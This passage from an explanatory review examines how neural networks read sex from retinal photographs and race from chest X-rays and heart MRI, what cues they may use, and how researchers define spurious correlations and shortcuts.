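| More of the upper quadrant on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More of the lower quadrant on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
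| More of the whole photograph covered by vessels | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

The effects shrank sharply in the larger set. This is what usually happens when researchers select the best results from a small sample, because some of them owe their size to luck, and it shows why the retest was necessary. Without it, four differences that probably do not exist, or are very small, would have counted as discoveries. (The paper reports nine successes in the first test, although its table shows ten below the usual threshold. The tenth, vessel coverage at the macula, did not go on to the retest.)

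The five findings that held up are not equally well supported. Their p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are reasonable for predictions made in advance, but total vessel length and coverage of the upper quadrant would have missed the significance threshold in a two-sided test. All the new photographs also came from a hospital that had supplied part of the training set, so the findings still need testing elsewhere. The darker area around the disc has some independent support, since the Japanese group had found higher green and blue intensities there in women.

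Even the strongest difference is a weak guide to an individual's sex. With an effect size of 0.30, a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman in about 58% of pairs. The best combination of the five measurements would rank about 65% of pairs correctly if the measurements varied independently. They do not, since a retina with more branches naturally has more branching points, so the true figure is probably lower.

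The study also leaves open whether the network used these features. Its saliency maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. In the randomization tests described earlier, guided backpropagation produced outlines resembling an edge detector's. Vessels and the rim of the optic disc are the most conspicuous edges in a retinal photograph, so such maps might highlight them regardless of what the network had learned. This does not undermine the five differences, which the researchers tested independently of the maps. To show that the network relied on those differences, the researchers would have had to alter only the vessels and measure how the network's output changed.

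### Teaching people to see the difference

The researchers then tried to teach the new features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side and tried to pick the man's. Participants did 100 trials before a lesson of about 15 minutes and 100 after it, all without feedback. The lesson described and illustrated the features, then ended with 50 practice pairs, with the right answer given each time.

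| | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did significantly better than guessing, which confirms that specialists could not do this task unaided. Afterwards, both groups were right about two-thirds of the time.

Delavari and colleagues report a very large effect size for the ophthalmologists (d = 2.63). This is the average gain of 14 percentage points divided by the spread of scores among participants, and it is large because the spread was small. It shows that nearly everyone improved by a similar amount, not that they became good at telling men's eyes from women's.

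The percentage correct on a test with pairs is equivalent to an AUC. The ophthalmologists' 65.9% is therefore comparable to the AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 for the network that inspired the lesson, and far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reported. If people's impressions follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

Dieck and colleagues had already tried teaching with single photographs. In an online quiz, they taught people to use the angle between two veins, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, slightly better than chance, and the best reached about 70%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than others. The later lesson seems to have worked better, even allowing for its easier task, perhaps because it covered several features.

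Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants adopted all the knowledge the researchers had extracted from the network. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because two observers can be equally accurate for different reasons. Participants also did about as well as an ideal combination of the five measurements would allow. People probably can't count branches that precisely by eye, so participants may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs. The study had no group that received the practice without the explanation, which would have shown how much the named features contributed. It also didn't test whether the skill lasted.

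The equal scores of experts and beginners have a precedent. Delavari and colleagues cite an experiment on sexing day-old chicks, a task that normally takes long experience. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly performed as well as professionals. Finding the feature is the hard part in such cases, and years of examining retinas for disease do not seem to help with that.

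### Looking for sex differences in disease

Predicting a patient's sex from a photograph has no medical use, since the clinic already has it on record. The same group therefore applied its method to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) used 2,967 photographs of affected eyes, selected so that men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar. Without this matching, a network could have predicted sex from a difference between the groups in disease severity, for example.

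Two versions of the network reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Their saliency maps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers hypothesize that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling at the macula, and men to abnormal new vessels.

So far these are only hypotheses, and the researchers have not yet reported testing them on new eyes. A simpler explanation is that a network choosing between two answers may take evidence for "female" from one place and evidence for "male" from another, whether or not the eye is diseased. Delavari and colleagues cited an earlier network, designed to make its evidence easier to locate, that took most of its evidence for women from the macula and most of its evidence for men from the optic disc. Before drawing conclusions about diabetes, researchers should compare the same network's results on diabetic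 and healthy eyes from the same clinics.

### What could produce the difference?

A trace of the camera or clinic is the least likely explanation. It would require men and women to have been photographed differently, but UK Biobank and the Singapore study each used one camera model for everyone. Such a trace should also be present throughout the image. Munk and colleagues examined 260 of their network's predictions by hand and found 145 right and 61 wrong where both the optic disc and the macula were visible, but only 25 right and 29 wrong where neither was. In the Singapore study, the AUC dropped to 0.69 for 649 photographs without the disc. That is still above chance, so the disc cannot be the only source of information.

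The study of schoolchildren supports the same conclusion. The researchers photographed the same children at the same school every year, and the AUC of their regression was 0.56 at age 8.5, then 0.46, 0.66 and, at age 11.5, 0.73. A trace of the camera would not become more informative as children approach puberty. The sample was small, but the pattern suggests that at least some of the differences develop with sexual maturity. Dieck et al. mention that colleagues had suggested, not entirely seriously, that networks were detecting mascara or eyelashes. The importance of the optic disc is also evidence against this.

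Body size is a more serious candidate. Men are taller, and a larger body might have a slightly different retina. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues tested this in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024). They used the regression from Kumejima to score each eye from 0 (typical of men) to 1 (typical of women). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64. Across everyone, the score had a correlation of −0.40 with height, so taller people tended to have more male-looking retinas. But within each sex the correlation was close to zero (0.01 among men and −0.04 among women). If height itself shaped these features, tall women should have had more male-looking retinas than short women, but they did not. The overall correlation arose only because men are taller and also have different retinas.

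Men's eyes were 0.43 millimetres longer on average, and within each sex, longer eyes had slightly more male-looking retinas (correlations of −0.12 in men and −0.13 in women). Eye length therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the score among people of the same sex. In men, the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the individual retinal measurements. Eye length could not be the whole cue in any case, because the averages and spreads in Kumejima imply that picking the longer eye as the male one would be right in only about 64% of pairs.

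Differences in eye length could still explain part of what Delavari and colleagues found. A camera with a fixed angle of view captures slightly more of the retina in a longer eye, and a larger area contains more vessels. In the larger test, men had only about 5% more branching points and 2% more total vessel length, so a small difference in eye size might account for much of the gap. The published measurements do not include eye length, but a repeat of the study could easily add it.

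*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) found that smokers had more male-looking retinas than non-smokers, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.57. The difference again disappeared within each sex. The overall difference arose because 69.5% of the men smoked but only 15.1% of the women. Other predictions from the retina could be confounded in the same way. In Kumejima, guessing that every man smokes and no woman does would give an AUC of about 0.78 for smoking, so a network could appear to detect smoking by detecting sex.

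Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had retinas that scored as somewhat more female than other women's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference appeared only in women aged 50 or over, and the researchers suggest that hormone levels before the menopause may be responsible. However, only 27 women had diabetes, and in an analysis of all the factors together, only sex remained significantly related to the score. The study therefore gives little reason to think that these diseases explain the cue.

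The Kumejima tests cover only the 42 measurements in the regression, and a network may use other features that depend more on eye length or body size. Still, ordinary anatomical differences in the vessels, the optic disc and the colour of the retina are the best-supported explanation so far. The choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, may also contribute. Munk and colleagues note that it is thicker in men, and their network's maps highlighted it more than any other area in cross-sectional scans.

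### Machine-found cues that people have since named

In one case from cancer research, people learned a useful cue from a network. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours. Features that pathologists already recorded, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then used another network to group small patches of the slides by appearance. The proportion of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

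The group most strongly associated with a poor prognosis showed clusters of highly abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers called this pattern the tumour adipose feature, and people could identify it with 87% to 95.5% accuracy. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists look for it in slides from 258 patients at an Italian centre. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at about 1.55 times the rate of those without it. The margin of error runs from 1.07 to 2.25, so the feature may add a good deal to a prognosis or very little.

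Pathologists could already see both the cells and the fat but had no reason to treat the combination as a separate sign, so the feature was easy to teach once someone had isolated it. The researchers also measured how much of the network's score their visible groups explained. None of the retinal studies described here did this for a network as accurate as that of Poplin and colleagues.

A more recent case involves DNA instead of images. In 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Prima Mente, which develops AI models for brain disease, reported on a model for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from blood. They traced much of its performance to the fragments' lengths. Laboratories can measure length directly, so researchers can now test this marker without the model. But the way staff store and process blood can also affect fragment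 length. If samples from patients and healthy people were handled differently, the marker could be an artefact, even though it is easy to name.

### How much of the invisibility is temporary?

People could see the tumour feature as soon as somebody pointed it out, but they have learned only part of the retinal cue. People who could not do the task at all learned within 15 minutes to rank about 66% of pairs correctly, so part of the cue was invisible only because nobody knew to look for it. A regression on measurements that doctors already understood reached 80%, but it needed software to measure dozens of quantities and combine them with weights.

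The best network ranks 97% of pairs correctly. These figures come from different populations, so subtracting one from another would be misleading, but they suggest that much of what the strongest networks use has not yet been identified. It may be many more small anatomical differences, which people might still learn, or the faint variations in brightness that Korot and colleagues suspect.

Researchers could learn more by applying the cancer study's method to one of the stronger retinal networks. They would measure how much of the network's score the known vessel, disc and colour features explain, then remove those features from the photographs and test how well the network still predicts sex. They could also train people for weeks instead of minutes, using the best features the analysis identified. If people still stopped improving at around 66%, the limit would probably lie in human vision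 and not in what eye doctors have learned to look for.

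## How do networks read race or ancestry from medical images?

Sex has a clear basis in the body, so it is not surprising in principle that retinal photographs contain signs of it. Race is harder to explain because the label partly records how people see themselves and one another. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' race from X-rays and other scans. On chest X-rays from the same sources as the training images, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. Radiologists had widely assumed the task was almost impossible, and the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at it.

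### Race and ancestry

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how others see a person and how that person identifies. They used patients' self-reported race. Genetic ancestry refers to descent, which researchers estimate from DNA. Race and ancestry are related but far from identical, and Gichoya and colleagues cite research that found more genetic variation within races than between them. Hospital records of race can also be inconsistent, so for one collection Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues had to use whichever race appeared most often across a patient's admissions (*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, 2026).

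If a network responds to inherited anatomy, its predictions should follow ancestry more closely than self-reported race. But racial categories in the United States are also associated with differences in work, living conditions and medical care. These can change the body over a lifetime and affect how sick people are when they reach a hospital and how staff take their X-rays. A network that predicts self-reported race could be using any of these. Gichoya and colleagues did not have patients' genetic ancestry, so their results concern self-reported race.

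### Performance at other hospitals

They used three large collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Atlanta (Emory). Networks trained on one collection and tested on another had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 for identifying Asian, Black and White patients. On chest CT scans, a network had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections. (The article's abstract gives external ranges of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for CT, and 0.81 for mammograms. Its tables show that the two upper limits and the mammogram figure come from tests on the same source as the training images.)

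The researchers then tested whether patient characteristics that might show up in an image could predict race by themselves.

| Information used | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | above 0.95 |

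None of these characteristics, as hospitals record them, can explain the result, but an X-ray contains more detail than the records. Body-mass index, for example, is calculated only from weight and height, so it does not show where a person carries fat or muscle. Disease may also matter more than the table suggests. When the researchers trained a network on images with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. The main article does not discuss this figure. The low AUC could mean that disease contributes to the prediction, or only that matching the groups left fewer images for training.

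### A signal spread across the image

Gichoya and colleagues next tried to find the signal by removing parts of the image. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were badly degraded, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

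Lower resolution had surprisingly little effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The signal was also hard to locate within the image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one square made little difference. A single square was usually enough for almost the same performance as the whole image, although some squares held little information. Networks did better on images without the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on the complete image. Covering the areas highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. The researchers also tested bone density, which earlier studies had found to differ on average between Black and White people. After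 they clipped the brightest pixels, which should remove most of the information about bone, networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.94 in two collections.

These tests rule out a single local cue, such as a marker in the corner, but they do not show whether the signal comes from the body or the equipment, because both can affect every part of an image. Fat and muscle change the brightness of the whole chest, but so do the scanner's settings and the software that adjusts contrast. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital system it came from, and that cue was largely technical.

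Gichoya and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that equipment was responsible. Their networks worked at new hospitals, and performance held up when the researchers used images from a single hospital or type of equipment. They add that in two of the collections, all patients were imaged in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That presumption is the weakest part of the argument, because staff often use a portable bedside machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. If one racial group tends to arrive sicker, more of its images will come from portable machines, even within one hospital. The same inequality could exist at many American hospitals, so a network that relied on this difference in the images could also work at new hospitals.

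### Signs of imaging practice

Later research suggests that imaging technique helps networks recognize race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as showing that recording parameters such as view position are major contributors. But view position alone could not produce the accuracy that Gichoya and colleagues found. If the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 60% of Black patients and 50% of White patients, predicting race from the view would give an AUC of only 0.55. To reach 0.97, the two percentages would have to differ by 94 points.

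Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the arrangement of the pixels. For each of nearly 300,000 X-rays, they calculated the percentage of pixels in each shade of grey. From these percentages alone, a program based on decision trees distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77.

Some of that performance probably came from recognising the source of the image. The researchers had pooled X-rays from three medical centres with MIMIC-CXR, and the same kind of program scored only 0.66 on images from the three centres and 0.60 on those from MIMIC-CXR. About 40% of the images from the centres were of Black patients, compared with 18% in MIMIC-CXR, so any sign of the source would have helped the program predict race in the pooled data.

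Their more controlled test is better evidence. They used only images of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, taken on one model of X-ray machine with the same tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A neural network using the grey percentages still separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.69. Networks given complete images from this model of machine had an AUC of 0.99, whether or not the researchers also held voltage and exposure constant. Differences in scanner model, voltage and exposure therefore can't be the main explanation. Posture, view position and image processing may still have varied with race.

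Age and sex can also influence the prediction. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested a network from Stanford on sets of Boston X-rays in which they varied how strongly race correlated with sex or age. The AUC for telling White patients from others was about 0.93 at one end of the range. It fell to 0.87 when all the White patients were women and all the others men, and to 0.85 in the corresponding test with age. (The abstract also reports a fall of about 0.07 for every 10% change in the mix, which is inconsistent with these figures.) The researchers conclude that the prediction may come mainly from other features, but an AUC of 0.85 under such an extreme mix suggests that most of it does not depend on age or sex.

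*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, concluding that models distinguish racial groups by confounders related to image acquisition and not by anatomy. Its system compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. On the researchers' own benchmark of known differences, the system's top answer scored only 47% for accuracy. The system also works from captions and descriptions, so it is likely to miss an anatomical difference that radiologists have no words for. Its output is useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot show that a network that predicts race uses the differences it lists.

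### Signs of the body

The best evidence that networks use a signal from the body comes from heart MRI. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used scans from 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank, matched for age and sex. All of them were scanned at the same site, with the same scanner and scanning sequence. A network still identified race with 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

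Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy to 55%, while blurring the heart and keeping everything else left it at 91%, so most of the usable signal was outside the heart. Heat maps were strongest over other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% of the test images, and over image artefacts in another 50%. Some MRI artefacts arise when the magnetic field interacts with tissue, so they can carry information about the body. For example, the skin and fat can appear again as faint echoes across the picture.

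The result comes from a test set of only 84 people, and the Black participants had a higher average body-mass index (28.6, compared with 26.9). Hand-drawn outlines of the heart alone were enough for 74% accuracy, so the heart also contains more information than the cropped images suggest. More importantly, MRI and X-rays form images in different ways, so a signal in one may be absent from the other.

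Race can also be predicted from data other than images. *Bias in vital signs* reports that a program could distinguish Black from White patients using only their vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 after exact matching for age. This could be because the patients' health differed or because the instruments work better on some people than on others.

On current evidence, imaging technique and the patient's body probably both contribute to networks' predictions of race from chest X-rays, in unknown proportions. The studies of each are compatible. View position can affect a network's predictions even if the network doesn't need it, and networks that can read race from images taken on one scanner may still use differences in technique where they exist.

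### Race from the retina

Networks can also predict race from retinal photographs. *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images* (Khan, Perera and colleagues, 2022) used 1,277 photographs of 760 people with diabetes in California. The network separated Caucasian patients from all others with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for separating men from women.

The test set had only 256 photographs. The researchers split the collection by photograph and do not report keeping both eyes of one person together, so the network may have been tested on people who were also in the training set. The clinics also used two types of camera, and if they served different populations, the network could have relied partly on differences between the cameras. Khan and colleagues are reassured that heat maps highlighted vessels and the macula rather than camera artefacts, but pigment or a camera's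 colour balance would affect those areas too. A doctor might be able to see some of this signal, unlike the sex cue, because retinal colour varies with pigmentation.

### Encoding race and using it

Predicting race, like predicting sex, has little medical value in itself. It matters because a network trained to detect disease could infer race from an image and change its diagnosis accordingly. A feature that reliably indicates race can still be a shortcut for detecting pneumonia if pneumonia happened to be more common in one racial group in the training data.

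Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that give racial groups different health outcomes. Their experiments do not show this, because the team trained networks to predict race and relied on other studies for evidence of unequal diagnoses. One of those studies, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), found that networks more often missed disease in patients who were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes. A network could produce this pattern without using race.

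Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race a disease network retains. They trained networks to detect diseases in MIMIC-CXR, froze everything before the output stage, and trained a new output stage to predict race. The AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from Boston and 0.62 on X-rays from Stanford, far below the results of networks trained specifically to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that retrained only the final layers of a network and got 0.66. That result is compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' own findings, although they treat it as a conflict, because an X-ray can contain a lot of information about race that a disease network mostly discards.

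A network can encode race without having learned that race helps with diagnosis. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Ben Glocker and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained to detect disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. Lee and colleagues provide an even clearer example. They trained networks to outline the heart, using images from only Black participants, only White participants or a mixture. In every case, a simple classifier could recover race from the network's internal features with about 95% accuracy. The networks trained on only one race could not have learned that race predicts anything, so their features differ by race because the images do.

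Removing the information therefore does not necessarily remove bias. Sutariya and Petersen tried masking everything outside the lungs, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, and evening out local contrast. The racial gap in the table is the average difference in disease AUC between racial groups.

| Images | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Stanford | Racial gap, Boston | Racial gap, Stanford |
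|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

The gap roughly doubled at the new hospital with every method. Masking removed the most information about race but did not narrow the gap, while evening out the contrast removed none and narrowed the gap slightly. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping as a way to reduce racial shortcuts. Race did become harder to read at Stanford, but that doesn't show the networks had been using it. The paper reports the gaps without margins of error, so the small differences between methods may be due to chance.

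### Unequal errors

According to MIT News (2024), Yang and colleagues compared many models and found that those that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. We would expect this if the models used demographic shortcuts, but it is a correlation, and models that encode more about race may differ in other ways. Lotfinia and colleagues add that, in Yang's study, models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

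Whether a model looks unfair also depends on the measure. A disease model gives each image a score, and the hospital counts scores above a chosen threshold as positive. Suppose one group's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones. A second group's scores follow the same curves shifted up by 0.4. The AUC is 0.92 within each group. But with a threshold of 1 for everyone, the model wrongly flags 16% of healthy patients in the first group and 27% in the second, and it detects 84% and 92% of the sick patients, respectively.

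Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. At a shared threshold, 107 models had a significant difference in false positives at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of 6. The pattern also appeared in models built on a network with random, untrained parameters, so it does not require a network that has learned to recognise race in its main training. (A small classifier on top of the random network did learn from the X-rays, and could have picked up some racial information.)

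These models could be using race even though their AUCs are equal across racial groups. Recognising race cannot help a model rank patients within one racial group, just as recognising the hospital system could not help the pneumonia network within one system. A model that used race as a shortcut could add a constant to every score in the group where the disease was more common, which would produce exactly the observed pattern. Differences in age, view position or other illnesses would also produce it. The test also had limited power to detect small differences in AUC, since only 2,082 of the patients were Black and 552 Hispanic.

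Some evidence favours these other causes. When Glocker and colleagues resampled their test data to balance race, age and disease prevalence, some of the differences in error rates shrank. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced the difference in missed diagnoses between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each view position. Neither adjustment required a model that encoded less information about race.

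Larger, general-purpose models may be a greater concern. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a study by Glocker's group that used 127,118 X-rays to compare a foundation model, trained to be adapted to many tasks, with an ordinary disease model. Sutariya and Petersen report that racial differences in the internal features were more pronounced in the foundation model. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, reports that in Glocker's results, performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. That figure comes from using a single threshold for all patients, so a different threshold might change it.

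*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a foundation model missed disease in female, younger and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists had. The model also encoded much more about race than the radiologists could see. The comparison with radiologists shows that the unequal errors are not simply inherent in the images, but it doesn't show that the model's encoding of race caused them. Lotfinia and colleagues mention a more direct test, which Brown and colleagues call shortcut testing. Researchers train one network to predict both the disease and the demographic attribute, then vary how strongly it encodes the attribute and check whether the unfairness changes.

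### Separating the body from the equipment

Nobody has identified a feature that explains most of networks' ability to read race from chest X-rays. The signal is spread across the image and partly remains when the image loses its structure, and networks can detect it when all the images come from one model of machine. The MRI results make soft tissue a plausible source, and view position and other aspects of technique probably contribute.

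Burns and colleagues suggest a prospective study that uses one machine with the same configuration and protocol for every scan, and controls for body-mass index and disease. A stronger version would randomly assign patients who are well enough to stand to different machines, views and settings, so that race would correlate with technique only by chance. Researchers could then test a network trained on ordinary hospital X-rays on these images without retraining it. The network would lose any accuracy that came from a link between race and technique, and any remaining accuracy would have to come from the patients. Scanning some volunteers twice with different settings would also show how much technique alone changes the network's score.

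The same study could begin to separate race from ancestry if participants also gave DNA samples. Researchers would compare people with similar ancestry who describe their race differently, and people of the same self-reported race with different ancestry. If the network's predictions followed ancestry, inherited anatomy would be the most likely source. If they followed self-reported race among people of similar ancestry, the network would probably be detecting how different living conditions had affected their bodies, because the random assignment would have ruled out the equipment as the explanation.

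## Can a shortcut be defined without mentioning the observer?

By the working definition, a shortcut fails in the conditions where the model is meant to work. The words "meant to" refer to somebody's plans. If the definition has to refer to plans, two hospitals with different plans for the same model could disagree about whether it has learned a shortcut, and both could be right. Several researchers have proposed definitions that seem to avoid referring to plans by relying on stability, causation or a direct comparison of features.

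### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause rather than from one variable influencing the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Far more gave one of four other reasons for objecting to a correlation.

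| Reason for objecting | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: the correlation does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: the cue has nothing to do with the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness: using the cue hurts or misrepresents people | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness: a person would not use the cue | 53 | 18% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers gave several reasons.

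Generalizability is close to the working definition, but it leaves open which new data a correlation has to hold on. Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a proud angler holding up a catch, labeled "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish is relevant to that label, but the photographer would probably say that the picture shows the angler.

Researchers can define relevance precisely when they invent the task and so know the formula for the label, but nobody has such a formula for pneumonia. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. The third entry agrees with the label in most training cases, but the formula does not contain it, so it is irrelevant by construction. They prove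 that when this agreement is nearly perfect, a simple network learns the third entry first. The network then correctly classifies almost every case where that entry agrees with the label and misclassifies almost all the others.

A correlation can generalize and still be harmful. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also remove harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. Critics of texture bias usually object that it is not human-like.

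Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Their count is good evidence that researchers use the word in several ways, but it cannot rule out a single definition that would work, since people often use a word loosely even when an exact definition is available.

### One cue in two clinics

At a hypothetical clinic with equal numbers of male and female patients, a disease affects 60% of the men and 20% of the women. A model that reads only the patient's sex is most accurate if it labels every man ill and every woman healthy. It is right about 60% of the men and 80% of the women, or 70% of patients overall. At a second hypothetical clinic, also with equal numbers of men and women, the disease affects 40% of both sexes. The same model is right about 40% of the men and 60% of the women there, or 50% overall. Labeling everyone healthy would be right 60% of the time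 at either clinic.

Suppose the staff use the same model to fill in a patient's sex where it is missing from a form. The model relies on the same cue in the same images, and it is just as accurate at the other clinic.

The cue therefore helps predict the disease at one clinic but not at the other, and it reliably identifies the patient's sex at both. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the target (what the model has to predict) and the range of use (the conditions in which it has to predict it), so the claim that sex is a shortcut is incomplete without both.

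Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote that shows the same dependence on the target. Rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, which made them appear to distinguish subtle differences in colour despite their poor colour vision. Smell guided them well, and it was a shortcut only because the researchers wanted to measure colour vision.

A definition that does not mention the observer would have to take the target and the range from the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation relative to a task, so its target does not come from the world. It also separates correlations that already exist in the world from those that arise when people collect the data. A signature that happens to appear on pictures of one kind of bird is a product of sampling. Water birds, however, really do live near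 water, so a watery background is a true sign of a water bird, and it is spurious only because the task is to recognise the bird itself. A correlation can therefore be spurious without being an accident of data collection.

### Stability across environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave the idea of stability a mathematical form. They divide the data into environments, which are the circumstances of collection, such as different places, times or instruments. A network turns each input X into a summary Φ(X). For the usual ways of measuring error, the summary supports an invariant prediction if, for any two environments e and e′ and any value h that the summary takes in both,

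E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

For an invariant cue, the average label for a given value of the cue is the same in every environment. If the label is yes-or-no, this means P(label | cue) stays the same. In the clinic example, the probability that a man has the disease is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, so sex is not an invariant cue to the disease.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but they reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test. After ordinary training, a network was right in 17.1% of test cases. Adding a penalty for relying on features whose relationship to the label differs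 between environments raised accuracy to 66.9%. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0%.

This method needs to know which pictures come from which environment. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that without this information, the same data can fit two cases with different unstable cues. When the two training environments are mixed, colour matches the label in 85% of cases and shape in 75%. The same mixture would arise if colour matched the label in 85% of cases in every environment, while shape matched it in 80% of cases in one and 70% in the other. Shape, not colour, would then be the unstable cue. Lin and colleagues built both versions and reversed the unstable cue in each version's test.

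| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did well in one version only because its built-in assumptions suited that version. Lin and colleagues also prove that for any mixture of this kind, some other process would produce the same data with different invariant features, so no analysis of the mixture alone can identify the spurious cue. This limits what people can learn from a dataset, but there is still a fact to learn. In each version one cue is stable, and knowing the environments was enough to find it.

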